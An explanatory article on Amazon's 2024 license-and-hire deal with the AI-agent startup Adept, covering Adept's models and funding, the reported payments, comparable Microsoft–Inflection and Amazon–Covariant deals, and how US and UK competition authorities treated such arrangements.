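# Amazon's 2024 deal with Adept and the AGI lab that came from it

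## Adept and Amazon before the deal, 2022 to mid-2024

The Amazon AGI SF Lab was a research team in San Francisco that Amazon announced in December 2024 and closed in July 2026. Its task was to build useful AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as clicking and typing in a web browser. For example, an agent would open an expense claim form and fill it in, while a chatbot might explain how to file the claim. The core of the lab came from Adept, a startup that had worked on agents since 2022. Amazon hired most of Adept's founders and researchers in June 2024 and licensed its technology, but did not buy the company.

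AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Amazon also has a department called AGI. The company defines AGI as a field of theoretical research that aims to create software with human-like intelligence and the ability to teach itself, a definition repeated in MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), the announcement of its first large model, describes general intelligence as a system that can do anything a human can do in front of a computer. By that definition, work on agents is already work on AGI, so a company that automated office chores could call itself a general-intelligence lab.

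Adept and Amazon were both training foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose general capability is at or near the best available at the time. Larger models cost more to train, and by 2024 that cost had become Adept's main difficulty.

### Founders and funding

Adept came out of stealth in April 2022 with $65 million from a first funding round led by the venture firms Greylock and Addition. According to Adept's launch release, chief executive David Luan had headed engineering at OpenAI and then run Google's large-model program. Ashish Vaswani, the chief scientist, and Niki Parmar, the chief technology officer, were among the Google researchers who invented the transformer in 2017. The transformer is the neural-network design behind most large language models (LLMs), which learn to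 generate text by training on huge amounts of it. GeekWire lists four more co-founders: Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot.

The founders complained that the models of the day could write well but could not do anything. Parmar also criticized Google, telling Kahn (2022) in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta* that it set up its AI research to improve existing products, whereas Adept could do research while building a new kind of product. She expected customers to have a minimal version within months.

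Parmar and Vaswani left in late 2022 to start Essential AI, which pursued a similar idea of transformer-based agents for business (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024, *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say*). Two of the three founders named in the launch release had therefore left before Adept announced its largest funding round. Luan declined to tell Forbes why they left.

That round, in March 2023, raised $350 million. General Catalyst and Spark Capital led it, and Microsoft, Nvidia and the venture arms of the software companies Atlassian and Workday also invested. Adept (2023) planned to spend the money on turning its technology into a product, training models and hiring. Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, puts total investment in the company at $414 million, which is $1 million less than the sum of the two announced rounds. The usual valuation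 of about $1 billion comes from anonymous sources, who told Forbes that Adept was worth "at least" that much. Adept had 25 employees at the time.

### How the software worked

Adept's first public demonstration, in mid-2022, used a database. Kahn describes a user typing a request for the name and population of every country, and the software returning a table. The user asked for a bar chart, which had too many bars to read, and then asked for only the six most populous countries. The labels still overlapped. When the user complained that the axis was hard to read, without saying what to change, the software angled the labels.

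ACT-1, which followed in September 2022, applied the same idea to a web browser. It was a transformer that Adept had connected to Chrome through an extension. After the user typed a request, the extension gave the model a simplified rendering of the visible part of the page, and the model chose an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. The extension carried out the action and gave the model the updated view, and the process repeated until the task was complete.

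Web pages often respond in ways nobody could have scripted. A menu may open, a search may return nothing, or a form may reject a date. The model looks at the page again after each action, so it can adjust the next one. In one of Adept's examples, a single sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing sales. The model was slow, and Adept sped up its demonstration videos. It also made mistakes, though Adept wrote that one piece of human feedback was enough to correct them.

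ACT-1 depended on Adept's special rendering of each page. The next version worked from the pixels on the screen, which required a multimodal model, one that takes in images as well as text. In October 2023 Adept released Fuyu-8B, a small version of the model behind its product, for others to download. Fuyu-8B has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Many multimodal models pass a picture through a separate network, an image encoder, before the language model receives anything. Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* describes a simpler design without one:

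1. The software cuts the image into small patches.
2. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a matrix learned in training. If *x* is the list of pixel values and *W* the matrix, the result *Wx* is a list of numbers of the same length as the one the model uses for a piece of text.
3. It feeds these lists into the transformer row by row, as if the patches were words in a sentence.
4. At the end of each row it inserts a special "newline" marker, from which the model can work out the shape of the picture.

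The design lets the model take images of any size or shape. This is useful for an agent because screens vary in shape, and shrinking a screenshot to a fixed square can make small text illegible.

Adept tested Fuyu-8B on four standard image benchmarks, three for answering questions and one for writing captions. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, it scored 74.2, behind two models of roughly similar size, LLaVA 1.5 (80) and Qwen-VL (79.5). It scored slightly higher than Qwen-VL on questions that need outside knowledge (60.6 against 58.6) and on questions about diagrams (64.5 against 62.3). These are respectable results for a small model with an unusually plain design, and Adept noted that such tests were not its focus.

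In November 2023 Adept opened a trial version of its product, Workflows. It ran on ACT-2, a model that Adept had adapted from the Fuyu family to understand screens and choose actions. ACT-2 took in the screen as pixels and acted through screen coordinates and keystrokes, much as a person uses a mouse and keyboard. Adept therefore did not need to build a separate connection to every program, and the model could work with content such as online maps, where the page's underlying code contains little information about what is displayed.

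A user could set up a workflow in plain language or write a short script. Adept's *Tips for the Advanced Editor* gives a two-line example. The first line is a request for the latest market capitalization on the screen, which the model returns as "$3.754 billion". The second is an instruction to click "The topmost 10-Q", a company's quarterly financial report. The script doesn't specify where the link is, so the model has to find it from the description. The user could run the steps one at a time or all together, and could see each step. Adept wanted a person to supervise because it shared the wider concern about the safety of fully autonomous agents.

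Adept (2023) acknowledged that Workflows often needed careful prompting and worked better on some sites than others. It reported more than 95% reliability for business customers whose workflows it had set up directly, but it did not say whether that meant whole workflows or single steps, and no outside test settles the question. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, a 24-step workflow runs without an error only about 29% of the time (0.95 to the power of 24). Adept later described automating workflows with up to dozens of steps, so if the 95% referred to complete runs, it was a strong result for 2023.

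The last model that Adept announced before the deal was Fuyu-Heavy, in January 2024. Adept (2024) called it the third most capable multimodal model in the world, after OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Ultra, which it put at 10 to 20 times the size. Its published scores on image tests were:

| Test | Fuyu-Heavy | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (questions with images from many academic subjects) | 48.3 | 47.9 | 59.4 |
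| VQAv2 (photographs) | 76.2 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 81.2 | 73.9 | 79.5 |
| ChartQA (charts and plots) | 75.4 | 74.1 | 80.8 |

The claim to third place rests on beating Gemini Pro, and the margin was 0.4 points on MMMU, the test Adept treated as standard. This was still a considerable achievement for a team of Adept's size. But all four tests measure how well a model answers questions about a picture. Adept also tested its models as agents internally, but published no scores from those tests alongside the four it reported.

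Adept still had to do some of the research needed to turn a model that understands screens into one that can finish a job. Its plans included reward modeling, in which a model learns to score behavior, and self-play, in which a system practices against or with itself. Both are often used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it try actions and adjusting it towards those that earn a reward. This method suits agents because it is often clear whether a long task succeeded (for example, whether an invoice is in the system), even when nobody has written down the right sequence of clicks.

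### Why Adept was under pressure

By the spring of 2024, Adept had spent two years building models and still had no widely available product. It was gradually admitting users to Workflows and choosing a few more business customers for 2024. *Amazon Onboards Adept* mentions plans to release a full agent product that year.

Accounts of Adept's commercial progress differ. In its June 2024 statement, quoted in Neowin's *Amazon poaches co-founders from agentic AI firm Adept*, the company described "happy beta customers" and a product running in "mission-critical production environments". Garfinkle and Goldman reported that it had struggled to win major commercial customers. Both could be true, because a few companies can be pleased with a trial without bringing in nearly enough revenue to pay for training large models.

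Adept's models were expensive. Luan had told Forbes in 2023 that Adept would first train powerful models and work out later how to make them cheaper and smaller. This plan made sense as long as investors kept funding it. Adept had raised $414 million, a large sum for a young company, but Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were all competing in the same field. In June 2024, Adept conceded that pursuing both general intelligence and a business product would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models" (quoted in GeekWire).

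In May 2024 The Information reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that Adept's leaders had spoken to large technology companies about a sale or partnership. Meta was one of them. It decided against a deal, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024).

The reported talks with Microsoft went further. Two sources told Garfinkle and Goldman in June that Adept had signed a term sheet, a preliminary outline of a deal, for something other than a standard acquisition. Microsoft's spokesperson replied that it had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part". The denial does not quite contradict the report, because three months earlier Microsoft had hired most of the staff of another startup, Inflection AI, and paid to license its technology without purchasing any part of it. This kind of arrangement is called a license-and-hire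 deal, or a reverse acquihire.

### Amazon's position

Amazon had plenty of money and one of the best-known AI products in the world, the voice assistant Alexa, which it launched in 2014. But it had built Alexa with an earlier generation of technology, using many small models and thousands of handwritten rules to turn short commands into actions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Amazon had no language model ready to put in a comparable product.

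In mid-2023 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, created a central team to build the company's "most ambitious" language models. He put Rohit Prasad, the head of Alexa, in charge, and Prasad would report directly to him. Jassy's email to staff appears in *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023). The team became the AGI organization, Amazon's department for large AI models. A former senior Alexa employee told The Information that Prasad brought about 8,000 of his 10,000 Alexa staff with him.

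Amazon's experience with Alexa did not transfer easily to building a conversational model. More than a dozen former employees described the difficulties in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024). People had mostly given Alexa brief orders, so the company had few real conversations to train a model on, and staff had to generate artificial ones. One research scientist said that the Alexa model had been trained on 3 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, and that most of the team's chips were an older Nvidia type.

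Amazon called these accounts dated and said it had hundreds of thousands of AI chips. However, many of the sources had left within the previous six months, and Alexa users could see the delay they described. Amazon had demonstrated a conversational Alexa in September 2023 but still had not released it widely by June 2024.

Amazon was also developing a much larger model. Hu (2023), in *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'*, reported from two anonymous sources that it had 2 trillion parameters, twice the reported size of GPT-4. Goldman's research scientist called the project "a joke" and said the largest model in progress had 470 billion parameters. Amazon declined to comment to Hu, so the model's true size is uncertain. Hu's sources said Amazon believed that its own models would make its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, more attractive to companies that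 wanted access to the best AI.

Meanwhile, Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in September 2023 and another $2.75 billion in March 2024, for a minority stake. Amazon said that under the agreement, Anthropic would use Amazon Web Services as its primary cloud provider and train future models on Amazon's chips, while Amazon's cloud customers would get access to Claude. The $4 billion total was nearly ten times what Adept had ever raised. The deal gave Amazon a strong model to sell, but Prasad's organization, whose staff came almost entirely from Alexa, was still responsible for building the models Amazon wanted to develop itself.

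## The June 2024 deal: who moved, what was licensed and who was paid

On Friday, June 28, 2024, Adept announced that Luan and several colleagues were leaving for Amazon. Rohit Prasad, the head of Amazon's AGI organization, welcomed them in a memo to his staff, which GeekWire published in full. An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that they had already joined by then.

Prasad named five founders: Luan, Odena, Nye, Elsen and Szot. Amazon now employed every founder who had still been at Adept.

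Luan reported to Prasad and led a new team called AGI Autonomy, which included most of the people from Adept. A few product designers went to Devices & Services, Amazon's hardware division. Prasad also gave Luan an existing Amazon group, the Automations team led by Shiv Vitaladevuni. That team was using foundation models to automate whole workflows, both digital and physical, and Prasad did not change its task.

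Adept split its original plan in two, according to its announcement, which Siegler quotes at length in *Behold*. The founders would pursue "useful general intelligence" at Amazon, and the remaining company would work only on products for agents. The two plans overlapped, because Prasad wanted Adept's technology to speed up Amazon's work on "digital agents that can automate software workflows", which is roughly what Adept was trying to sell. Adept became a small company working on the same problem as its founders, who now had Amazon's money behind them.

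### The license

Prasad said Amazon was licensing Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models and "a few datasets". Neither company published a more detailed list. The models were presumably Fuyu and related models, and the agent technology probably included the software that turns a model's output into clicks and keystrokes. Adept wrote that it would keep using its models, agent data, web interaction software and custom infrastructure. Of these, only the infrastructure has no obvious counterpart in Prasad's list.

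Amazon's license to Adept's technology was non-exclusive. Adept still owned the technology, could keep building on it, and could in principle license it to Amazon's competitors. Microsoft's license from Inflection was also non-exclusive, and McKay points out in *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* that Inflection could "theoretically" sell its models to other cloud providers.

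The right to use existing models loses value quickly. Albergotti noted that leading models soon become obsolete and that Amazon would need to build much larger ones than Adept's. This problem affected Adept more severely, because it kept the right to sell its existing models but lost most of the people who could have trained their successors.

A non-exclusive license can still restrict the seller in other ways. Amazon did not disclose its contract terms with Adept, so it is unclear whether Adept was free to sell to anyone.

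### Adept after the founders left

Zach Brock, Adept's head of engineering, became chief executive, and Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product. Brock had been a senior engineering manager at Meta before joining Adept in June 2023. The Org's *Zach Brock* also lists an earlier job at the payments company Square and time running Common Networks, a wireless-networking startup he co-founded that raised over $35 million. His background in engineering and running a small company suited a business that was giving up research on new models.

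Adept had attributed the change to the burden of fundraising. A Wall Street Journal article by Berber Jin and colleagues, reprinted in Low's *Flailing AI Startups Seek Licensing Fee/Acqui-Hire Bailouts From Big Tech* (2024), gave more detail. One of its sources said that the technology had cost more to build than the founders expected. In the spring, Luan's team had asked both Salesforce and Microsoft about buying the company. The smaller Adept would use and sell its existing technology rather than create new models.

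The reported headcounts seem to conflict:

- GeekWire found about 100 Adept employees on LinkedIn.
- Amazon said that about 20 people would remain at Adept.
- Albergotti reported in August that Adept still had about a third of its employees.
- Jin and colleagues reported that Luan and some 50 others had moved and about 25 had stayed.

The last two agree. If 51 people moved and 25 stayed, Adept had 76 employees before the deal and kept 33% of them. *Amazon Onboards Adept* also reports that Amazon hired two-thirds of the staff. Amazon's figure of 20 is a little lower, but it was approximate and came a month earlier. The LinkedIn figure is the least reliable, because people can be slow to update their profiles after leaving a job. GeekWire's *Amazon hires Covariant founders, inks licensing deal with robotics AI startup* contradicts the other accounts, reporting that a third of Adept's employees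 joined Amazon. This looks like a mix-up between those who left and those who stayed.

Amazon took about twice as many people as it left at Adept, but Prasad wrote in his memo that the founders and "a few other" team members were joining Amazon and that "several" people were staying at Adept.

Little is known about what Adept did after the June 2024 deal. In 2025, Sramana Mitra found no valuation or financial figures from after it. AI Engineer's editors checked their conference directory entry, *Adept*, against company sources in November 2026, and it describes the company in the present tense but mentions nothing after the deal. The entry is weak evidence that Adept still exists, and slightly better evidence that it has released no major new model.

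### Following the money

Amazon has not published what it paid, so the figures come from anonymous sources. Albergotti reported on August 2, 2024 that Adept would receive around $25 million and that its investors would recover roughly the $414 million they had invested. The founders arranged for the investors to be repaid out of Amazon's payment, not by Amazon directly, and some of Albergotti's sources said Luan oversaw the process.

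If all of this money came from Amazon, the total was about $439 million ($414 million plus $25 million). But Jin and colleagues reported a license fee of about $330 million, which, together with Adept's remaining cash, was enough to repay the investors. Citing three people with knowledge of the transaction, Griffith and Metz reported a fee of "at least $330 million" in *New AI deal*, a New York Times article from the same month. The newspaper repeated that figure in May 2025, in *The Times and Amazon announce an AI licensing deal*.

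Adept's own cash explains the gap. The $330 million fee was $84 million less than the $414 million repaid, and the company was also left with $25 million, so $109 million would have had to come from Adept's cash. The true amount may have been smaller, because the Times reported $330 million as a minimum.

This sum also gives a rough idea of how close Adept was to running out of money. If it had $109 million left, it had spent about $305 million of what it raised, ignoring any revenue. That is around $11 million a month over the roughly 27 months since its launch. At that rate the remaining cash would have lasted less than ten months, and the rising cost of training competitive models would probably have shortened that. Adept would have needed another large funding round soon, though it was not yet insolvent.

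Griffith and Metz also reported that Amazon offered the Adept employees who joined a $100 million retention bonus, which is paid to employees for staying with a company, usually for a fixed period. Divided equally among 51 people, it would be nearly $2 million each, although the founders may well have received much more than the rest. The bonus and the license fee together bring Amazon's commitment to at least $430 million. This total is close to the $439 million above only by coincidence, because the bonus went to employees and did not help repay investors.

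### What each kind of deal provides

Amazon could have done something more familiar, either buying Adept or offering jobs to the people it wanted and paying Adept nothing. The table shows how these options usually differ from a license-and-hire deal.

| | Purchase | Ordinary hiring | License-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Owns the company, including its technology, contracts and debts | Gets the people, but no right to use the startup's code or data | Gets the people it chooses and the right to use the technology, without owning the company |
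| Founders | Receive payment for their shares, and often a job | Get a job, but leave their investors with a weakened company | Get a job, and can arrange for investors to receive some money |
| Investors | Receive payment for their shares | Receive nothing, and keep shares worth much less | Receive money from the license fee if the startup passes it on, and may keep their shares |
| Remaining staff | Work for the buyer or lose their jobs; may receive payment for shares | Keep their jobs in a company without its leaders or new money | Keep their jobs in a smaller company with some cash; may receive no share of the payout |

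Technology companies have long bought startups mainly for their staff, a practice known as acqui-hiring. Michael Cusumano, a business professor at MIT, told O'Brien and Parvini of the Associated Press in July 2024 that it was "a new twist" to take most of the employees, license the technology and leave behind a company that was "not really competing". He thought Adept would probably have preferred an outright sale.

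John Coyle, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, saw nothing new in the deal. He called it "a straight up poach" and compared it with a 1950s case in which people leaving a New York advertising agency took roughly 100 colleagues with them. He spoke before reports in August that Adept's investors would get their money back. The comparison fits the hiring better than the payments, because a company that poaches a competitor's staff does not normally help reimburse the competitor's shareholders.

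One reason for a buyer to pay for a license when it mainly wants the people is legal protection. Researchers who change employers tend to do similar work in their new jobs, and their former company or its investors may claim that they took its ideas with them. Siegler gives this as one of Microsoft's reasons for paying for the rights to Inflection's models. Amazon faced the same risk because it was hiring Adept's team to build agents.

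Amazon said it did not consider the deal an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. This is plausible because Amazon had no particular need for a few trial customers or a second set of managers. Amazon may also have wanted to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Three people who had been involved in such deals told Griffith and Metz that this was a motive for large companies, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, sent Amazon questions about Adept that summer.

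The main weakness of this kind of deal for the buyer is that employees can leave. Elsen left Amazon after four months, and Odena and Nye after about a year, according to LinkedIn profiles that GeekWire reviewed. Buying Adept would not have prevented this, but Amazon would have owned what they had built instead of only licensing it. A buyer can also acquire selected parts of a company, as Amazon did in November 2026, according to *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* (Deutscher, 2026).

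### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, in March 2024, was the model for Amazon's. Its terms are also much better documented, because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it and published the outline of the contracts. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists five parts, with the prices removed:

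1. Microsoft offered jobs to almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
2. It paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property.
3. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use it.
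5. It agreed to lend Inflection some of its former engineers for technical support during a transition period.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy all of Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Inflection's chatbot, users or brand. Amazon gave a similar explanation for not buying Adept.

Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported the approximate total price in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*. The companies then confirmed $620 million for the license and $33 million for the waiver of claims, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. The higher figure in that title is one source's estimate that includes pay packages for Suleyman and the other employees. McKay put the renegotiated credit line at $140 million.

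Inflection promised its first-round investors $1.50 per dollar invested, and its second-round investors $1.10. These terms are hard to reconcile with the other figures. The second round raised $1.3 billion, so paying all of its investors in cash would have cost $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. Yet according to an internal document that Fast Company saw, buying back shares was expected to cost $380 million. Inflection did have other money, and McKay reported that investors could keep their shares, so perhaps only some of them took cash. It is therefore unclear whether every Inflection investor made a profit.

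### Amazon and Covariant

Amazon used the same structure at the end of August 2024 with Covariant, a startup that developed AI for warehouse robots. Amazon hired three of the founders, Peter Chen, Pieter Abbeel and Rocky Duan, along with about a quarter of the startup's more than 160 employees. By May 2025 Abbeel was working with Luan on Amazon's AGI research, according to the New York Times.

The license, again non-exclusive, covered RFM-1, a model that lets robots follow text or image commands. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* explains that Amazon wanted the model because Amazon had more than 750,000 robots, whereas Covariant maintained hundreds. Covariant kept most of its employees and its existing customers, and one of its founders, Tianhao Zhang, stayed to run it with the new chief executive, Ted Stinson. It was much better placed to continue than Adept, which had lost all of its founders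 and most of its staff.

Amazon did not announce a price for its deal with Covariant. A whistleblower later valued it at $380 million in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. According to Fabbri, in *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon's AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws*, the complaint also described contract terms that restricted Covariant's ability to sell its technology to other companies, which would leave it a "zombie" company. Amazon said the deal's structure was legal. If the allegation is accurate, Covariant had much less freedom than the term "non-exclusive license" implies.

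| | Inflection | Adept | Covariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and date | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Amazon, August 2024 |
| Share of staff hired | Almost all | About two-thirds | About a quarter |
| Reported payment | $653 million (license and waiver) | At least $330 million (license) | $380 million (whistleblower's figure) |
| Money raised from investors | $1.5 billion | $414 million | $222 million |
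| Last reported valuation | $4 billion | About $1 billion | $625 million |
| Reported return per dollar invested | $1.10 or $1.50 | About $1.00 | Not reported |

Each buyer paid well below the startup's last valuation, at about 16% for Inflection, 33% for Adept and 61% for Covariant. Adept was also the cheapest per person hired. Its license fee comes to about $6.5 million for each employee who moved, or $8.4 million with the retention bonuses, compared with over $9 million before any bonuses for Covariant and for Inflection, which had about 70 employees. These comparisons are crude because the payments also bought technology, but they don't suggest that Amazon overpaid for Adept by the standards of the time.

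### Were the terms fair?

Albergotti argued that Adept had three assets, its people, its sales business and its models, and that Amazon wanted only the people. Amazon could have hired them with large bonuses and paid the investors nothing. But founders who might want to start another company have good reason not to abandon their previous investors, and the license fee let Adept's founders leave on good terms. The investors got their money back from a company that might otherwise have failed.

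Luan has also defended such deals, calling them "perfectly rational" for companies like Amazon in an interview with The Verge (Ha, 2025, *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*). He said he hoped people would remember him for his research rather than for inventing a deal structure.

A refund is still a poor result for venture investors, who rely on a few large successes because most startups fail. Adept's investors did not even earn interest. At 5% a year, the $350 million from the March 2023 round would have earned about $22 million by the time of the deal. Albergotti acknowledged that they were unhappy but thought they would not complain, because a reputation for complaining makes it harder to get into future deals. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they thought the terms were fair.

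The low return, though, resulted mainly from Adept's weak position, not from the deal's structure. Google made the same kind of deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, and Griffith and Metz reported that Character.AI's investors received two and a half times their money. Adept had less than a year's cash, and at least two possible partners, Meta and Microsoft, had not gone through with a deal. An ordinary purchase might not have raised more.

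A better objection is that the founders in a license-and-hire deal negotiate their own future pay and the investors' refund with the same buyer, which might put more into the license if it spent less on bonuses. A startup's owners normally have to approve its sale, so they can reject a price they consider too low, but they have no vote on whether employees take jobs elsewhere. Matt Turck, an investor at FirstMark Capital, told Griffith and Metz that the structure "breaks down the alignment" between founders, employees and investors. Purchases often include retention bonuses too, so the conflict is not unique to these deals, but here the investors have less power to resist it. They still have some, since Microsoft would hardly have paid $33 million for a waiver if it had seen no risk of a lawsuit.

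The employees who stayed at Adept had the weakest claim on the money. Griffith and Metz wrote that workers in their position "do not get to partake in the financial spoils" of such deals. The $100 million bonus was for people who joined Amazon, and nearly all of the license fee went to investors. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, objected that everyone involved in building a company deserves a reward. People work at startups for lower pay partly because they own shares that could become valuable. They may stop accepting lower pay if a buyer can take the most valuable parts of the company without paying for those shares.

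How much the remaining staff lost depends on what would have happened without the deal. Startup investors usually have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If Adept's investors had that right, selling the whole company for $330 million would probably have left the employees' shares worth little, since Adept's cash and the sale price together barely exceeded what the investors had put in. A sale might have brought the staff jobs at Amazon, or severance pay. Instead they got a company with about $25 million, or roughly $1 million for each person who stayed. That could support a small software business for a couple of years, but not the development of new large models, which would cost upward of $100 million according to the Wall Street Journal article.

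## How competition authorities treated the deal

Most of Adept's team had already joined Amazon when the deal became public. If Amazon had bought the company instead, it would almost certainly have had to notify the US government first and wait about a month. Nothing public suggests that Amazon filed a notification for this deal.

### Which deals companies must report

In the US, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies planning certain large deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice in advance, using a form with information about each business. The FTC explains that the companies may not close the deal until a waiting period has passed or the government has ended it early. During this period, typically 30 days, the agencies decide whether to issue a "second request", which begins an in-depth investigation.

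For 2024 the FTC raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from $111.4 million to $119.5 million. The new figure took effect on March 6, almost four months before the Adept deal. According to the law firm Jones Day's *U.S. Merger Notification Threshold Increases to $119.5 Million* (2024), voting securities (such as ordinary shares), interests in non-corporate businesses, and assets all count towards that sum.

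Deals worth between $119.5 million and $478 million had to be reported only if the companies themselves were also large enough. In general, one party needed sales or assets of at least $239 million and the other at least $23.9 million, according to Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Announces New HSR Thresholds* (2024). Amazon's reported license fee of at least $330 million was nearly three times the $119.5 million minimum for deals. Amazon far exceeded the higher company threshold, and Adept, with perhaps $109 million in cash, probably exceeded the lower one. Amazon would therefore have had to report a purchase of Adept at that price unless an exemption applied.

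Amazon did not buy any shares in Adept. It also did not acquire the employees as assets, because a company does not own its staff. Each person resigns and signs a new contract. The license was non-exclusive, so Adept still owned the technology. (An exclusive license is closer to a sale, because the owner can no longer license the technology to anyone else.) On this reading, Amazon could spend hundreds of millions of dollars without acquiring anything that counted towards the threshold.

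Companies that make such deals tend to agree with this reading. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that in their view "they don't have to file with us at all".

This view carries some legal risk. The law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) points out that the HSR rules prohibit companies from structuring a deal to avoid notification. The agencies can also investigate deals that companies did not have to report. The main advantage for the buyer is that it can complete the deal before regulators know about it.

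### The FTC's questions about Adept

On July 16, 2024, 18 days after Adept's announcement, Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024) reported that the FTC had asked Amazon for more information about the deal, citing one person familiar with the matter. CNBC confirmed the inquiry through its own source, and Semafor also confirmed it. Amazon, Adept and the FTC declined to comment to Reuters.

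The inquiry was informal, and Reuters noted that such inquiries do not necessarily lead to an official investigation or enforcement. The FTC was already investigating whether Microsoft had designed its Inflection deal to avoid disclosure. In January, it had also demanded documents about several AI partnerships, including Amazon's with Anthropic.

In a July 11 letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2024), senators also urged the FTC and the Justice Department to act against technology companies that were harming competition. They named "reverse acqui-hiring" among the practices that concerned them.

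The FTC has not announced any outcome of its Adept inquiry, whether a lawsuit, a settlement, a fine or a decision to close it. It may have received satisfactory answers and ended the inquiry without saying so. The questions did not deter Amazon from this kind of deal, since it used the same structure with Covariant about six weeks after the Reuters report.

### The UK ruling on Inflection

The CMA, the UK competition authority, published a ruling on Microsoft's deal with Inflection. It opened a merger inquiry on July 16, 2024, the day of the Reuters report on Adept, and cleared the deal on September 4, according to its case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It concluded that the deal was a merger it had the power to review, but that the merger did not threaten competition.

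Under UK law, a merger requires two "enterprises" to come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so there can be a merger even if the buyer does not acquire a legal entity. Under the CMA's existing guidance, employees alone could be an enterprise if their know-how allowed an activity to continue. But according to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not previously considered a case of this kind in practice.

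Microsoft argued that it had simply hired people in a free labor market. It said each had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. It also said that the license only protected its new employees from lawsuits and that Inflection still owned its products. In legal terms, Microsoft said, it had acquired only "bare assets", which any company can get by buying equipment and recruiting staff.

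To test this, the CMA considered whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by acquiring the same assets separately on the open market, and decided that it had. A company that recruits dozens of engineers from different places has to turn them into a team, whereas Microsoft got one that already had projects, priorities and habits of working together, and that continued to develop consumer AI after the move.

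The authority also reasoned that AI technology soon becomes obsolete unless people who understand it keep developing it, so the team is the core of the business. It considered the team and its know-how enough to count as an enterprise, and the license strengthened that conclusion.

The CMA was not persuaded by the argument about individual offers either. Microsoft's offers were conditional on the waiver of legal claims. The employees made their own choices, but only after the two companies had negotiated terms.

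The CMA still needed a sufficient connection to the UK. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA relied on another test, which asks whether Microsoft and Inflection supplied the same kind of service and together had at least 25% of its supply. It measured their shares by visits from the UK to chatbot websites in February 2024, and counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. The combined share was 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed no more than 5 percentage points. Without ChatGPT, the deal would probably have failed this test.

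Inflection's weakness as a competitor is also why the CMA cleared its deal with Microsoft. Its chatbot, Pi, had very few UK visits and had not increased or sustained its user numbers. Pi's distinguishing feature was emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see this as much of a threat and could have copied it. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers who had engaged with its offering identified a feature that made it more attractive than those of established suppliers.

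### What the ruling would imply for Adept

No authority has published a ruling on the Adept deal, so we can only infer how the CMA's reasoning would apply to it. That reasoning is still useful for testing the two main arguments about the deal. One is that Amazon took over a company's productive core without review, and the other is that it merely hired people who were free to leave.

The facts largely support the claim that Amazon took over Adept's productive core. Luan's team continued its work on agents at Amazon, while Adept stopped developing new models. Adept's remaining staff kept the product and its customers, so Amazon did not take over the whole business. But under UK law, taking over part of a business's activities can be enough to count as a merger, and Adept's model research would probably qualify.

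No authority is known to have reviewed the deal before it took effect. This matters less because a review would probably have approved it. Adept had few customers, much larger competitors and less than a year's cash. When the CMA reviewed the Inflection deal, it used the conditions before the deal as its comparison because nobody had proposed a different one. Amazon could have proposed a different comparison by arguing that Adept would soon have had to stop training large models anyway.

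Adept's case might have been harder to decide than Inflection's because Adept specialized in agents, a field with hardly any market yet, while Inflection was a minor player in an established chatbot market. The CMA noted in its Inflection decision that developers were only beginning to build assistants that act for users, and that nobody had identified objective criteria for assessing them. A regulator would have had to guess how important Adept might become. Adept was one of the few companies with an agent product in trials, which is a reason not to dismiss it as a competitor based on its sales.

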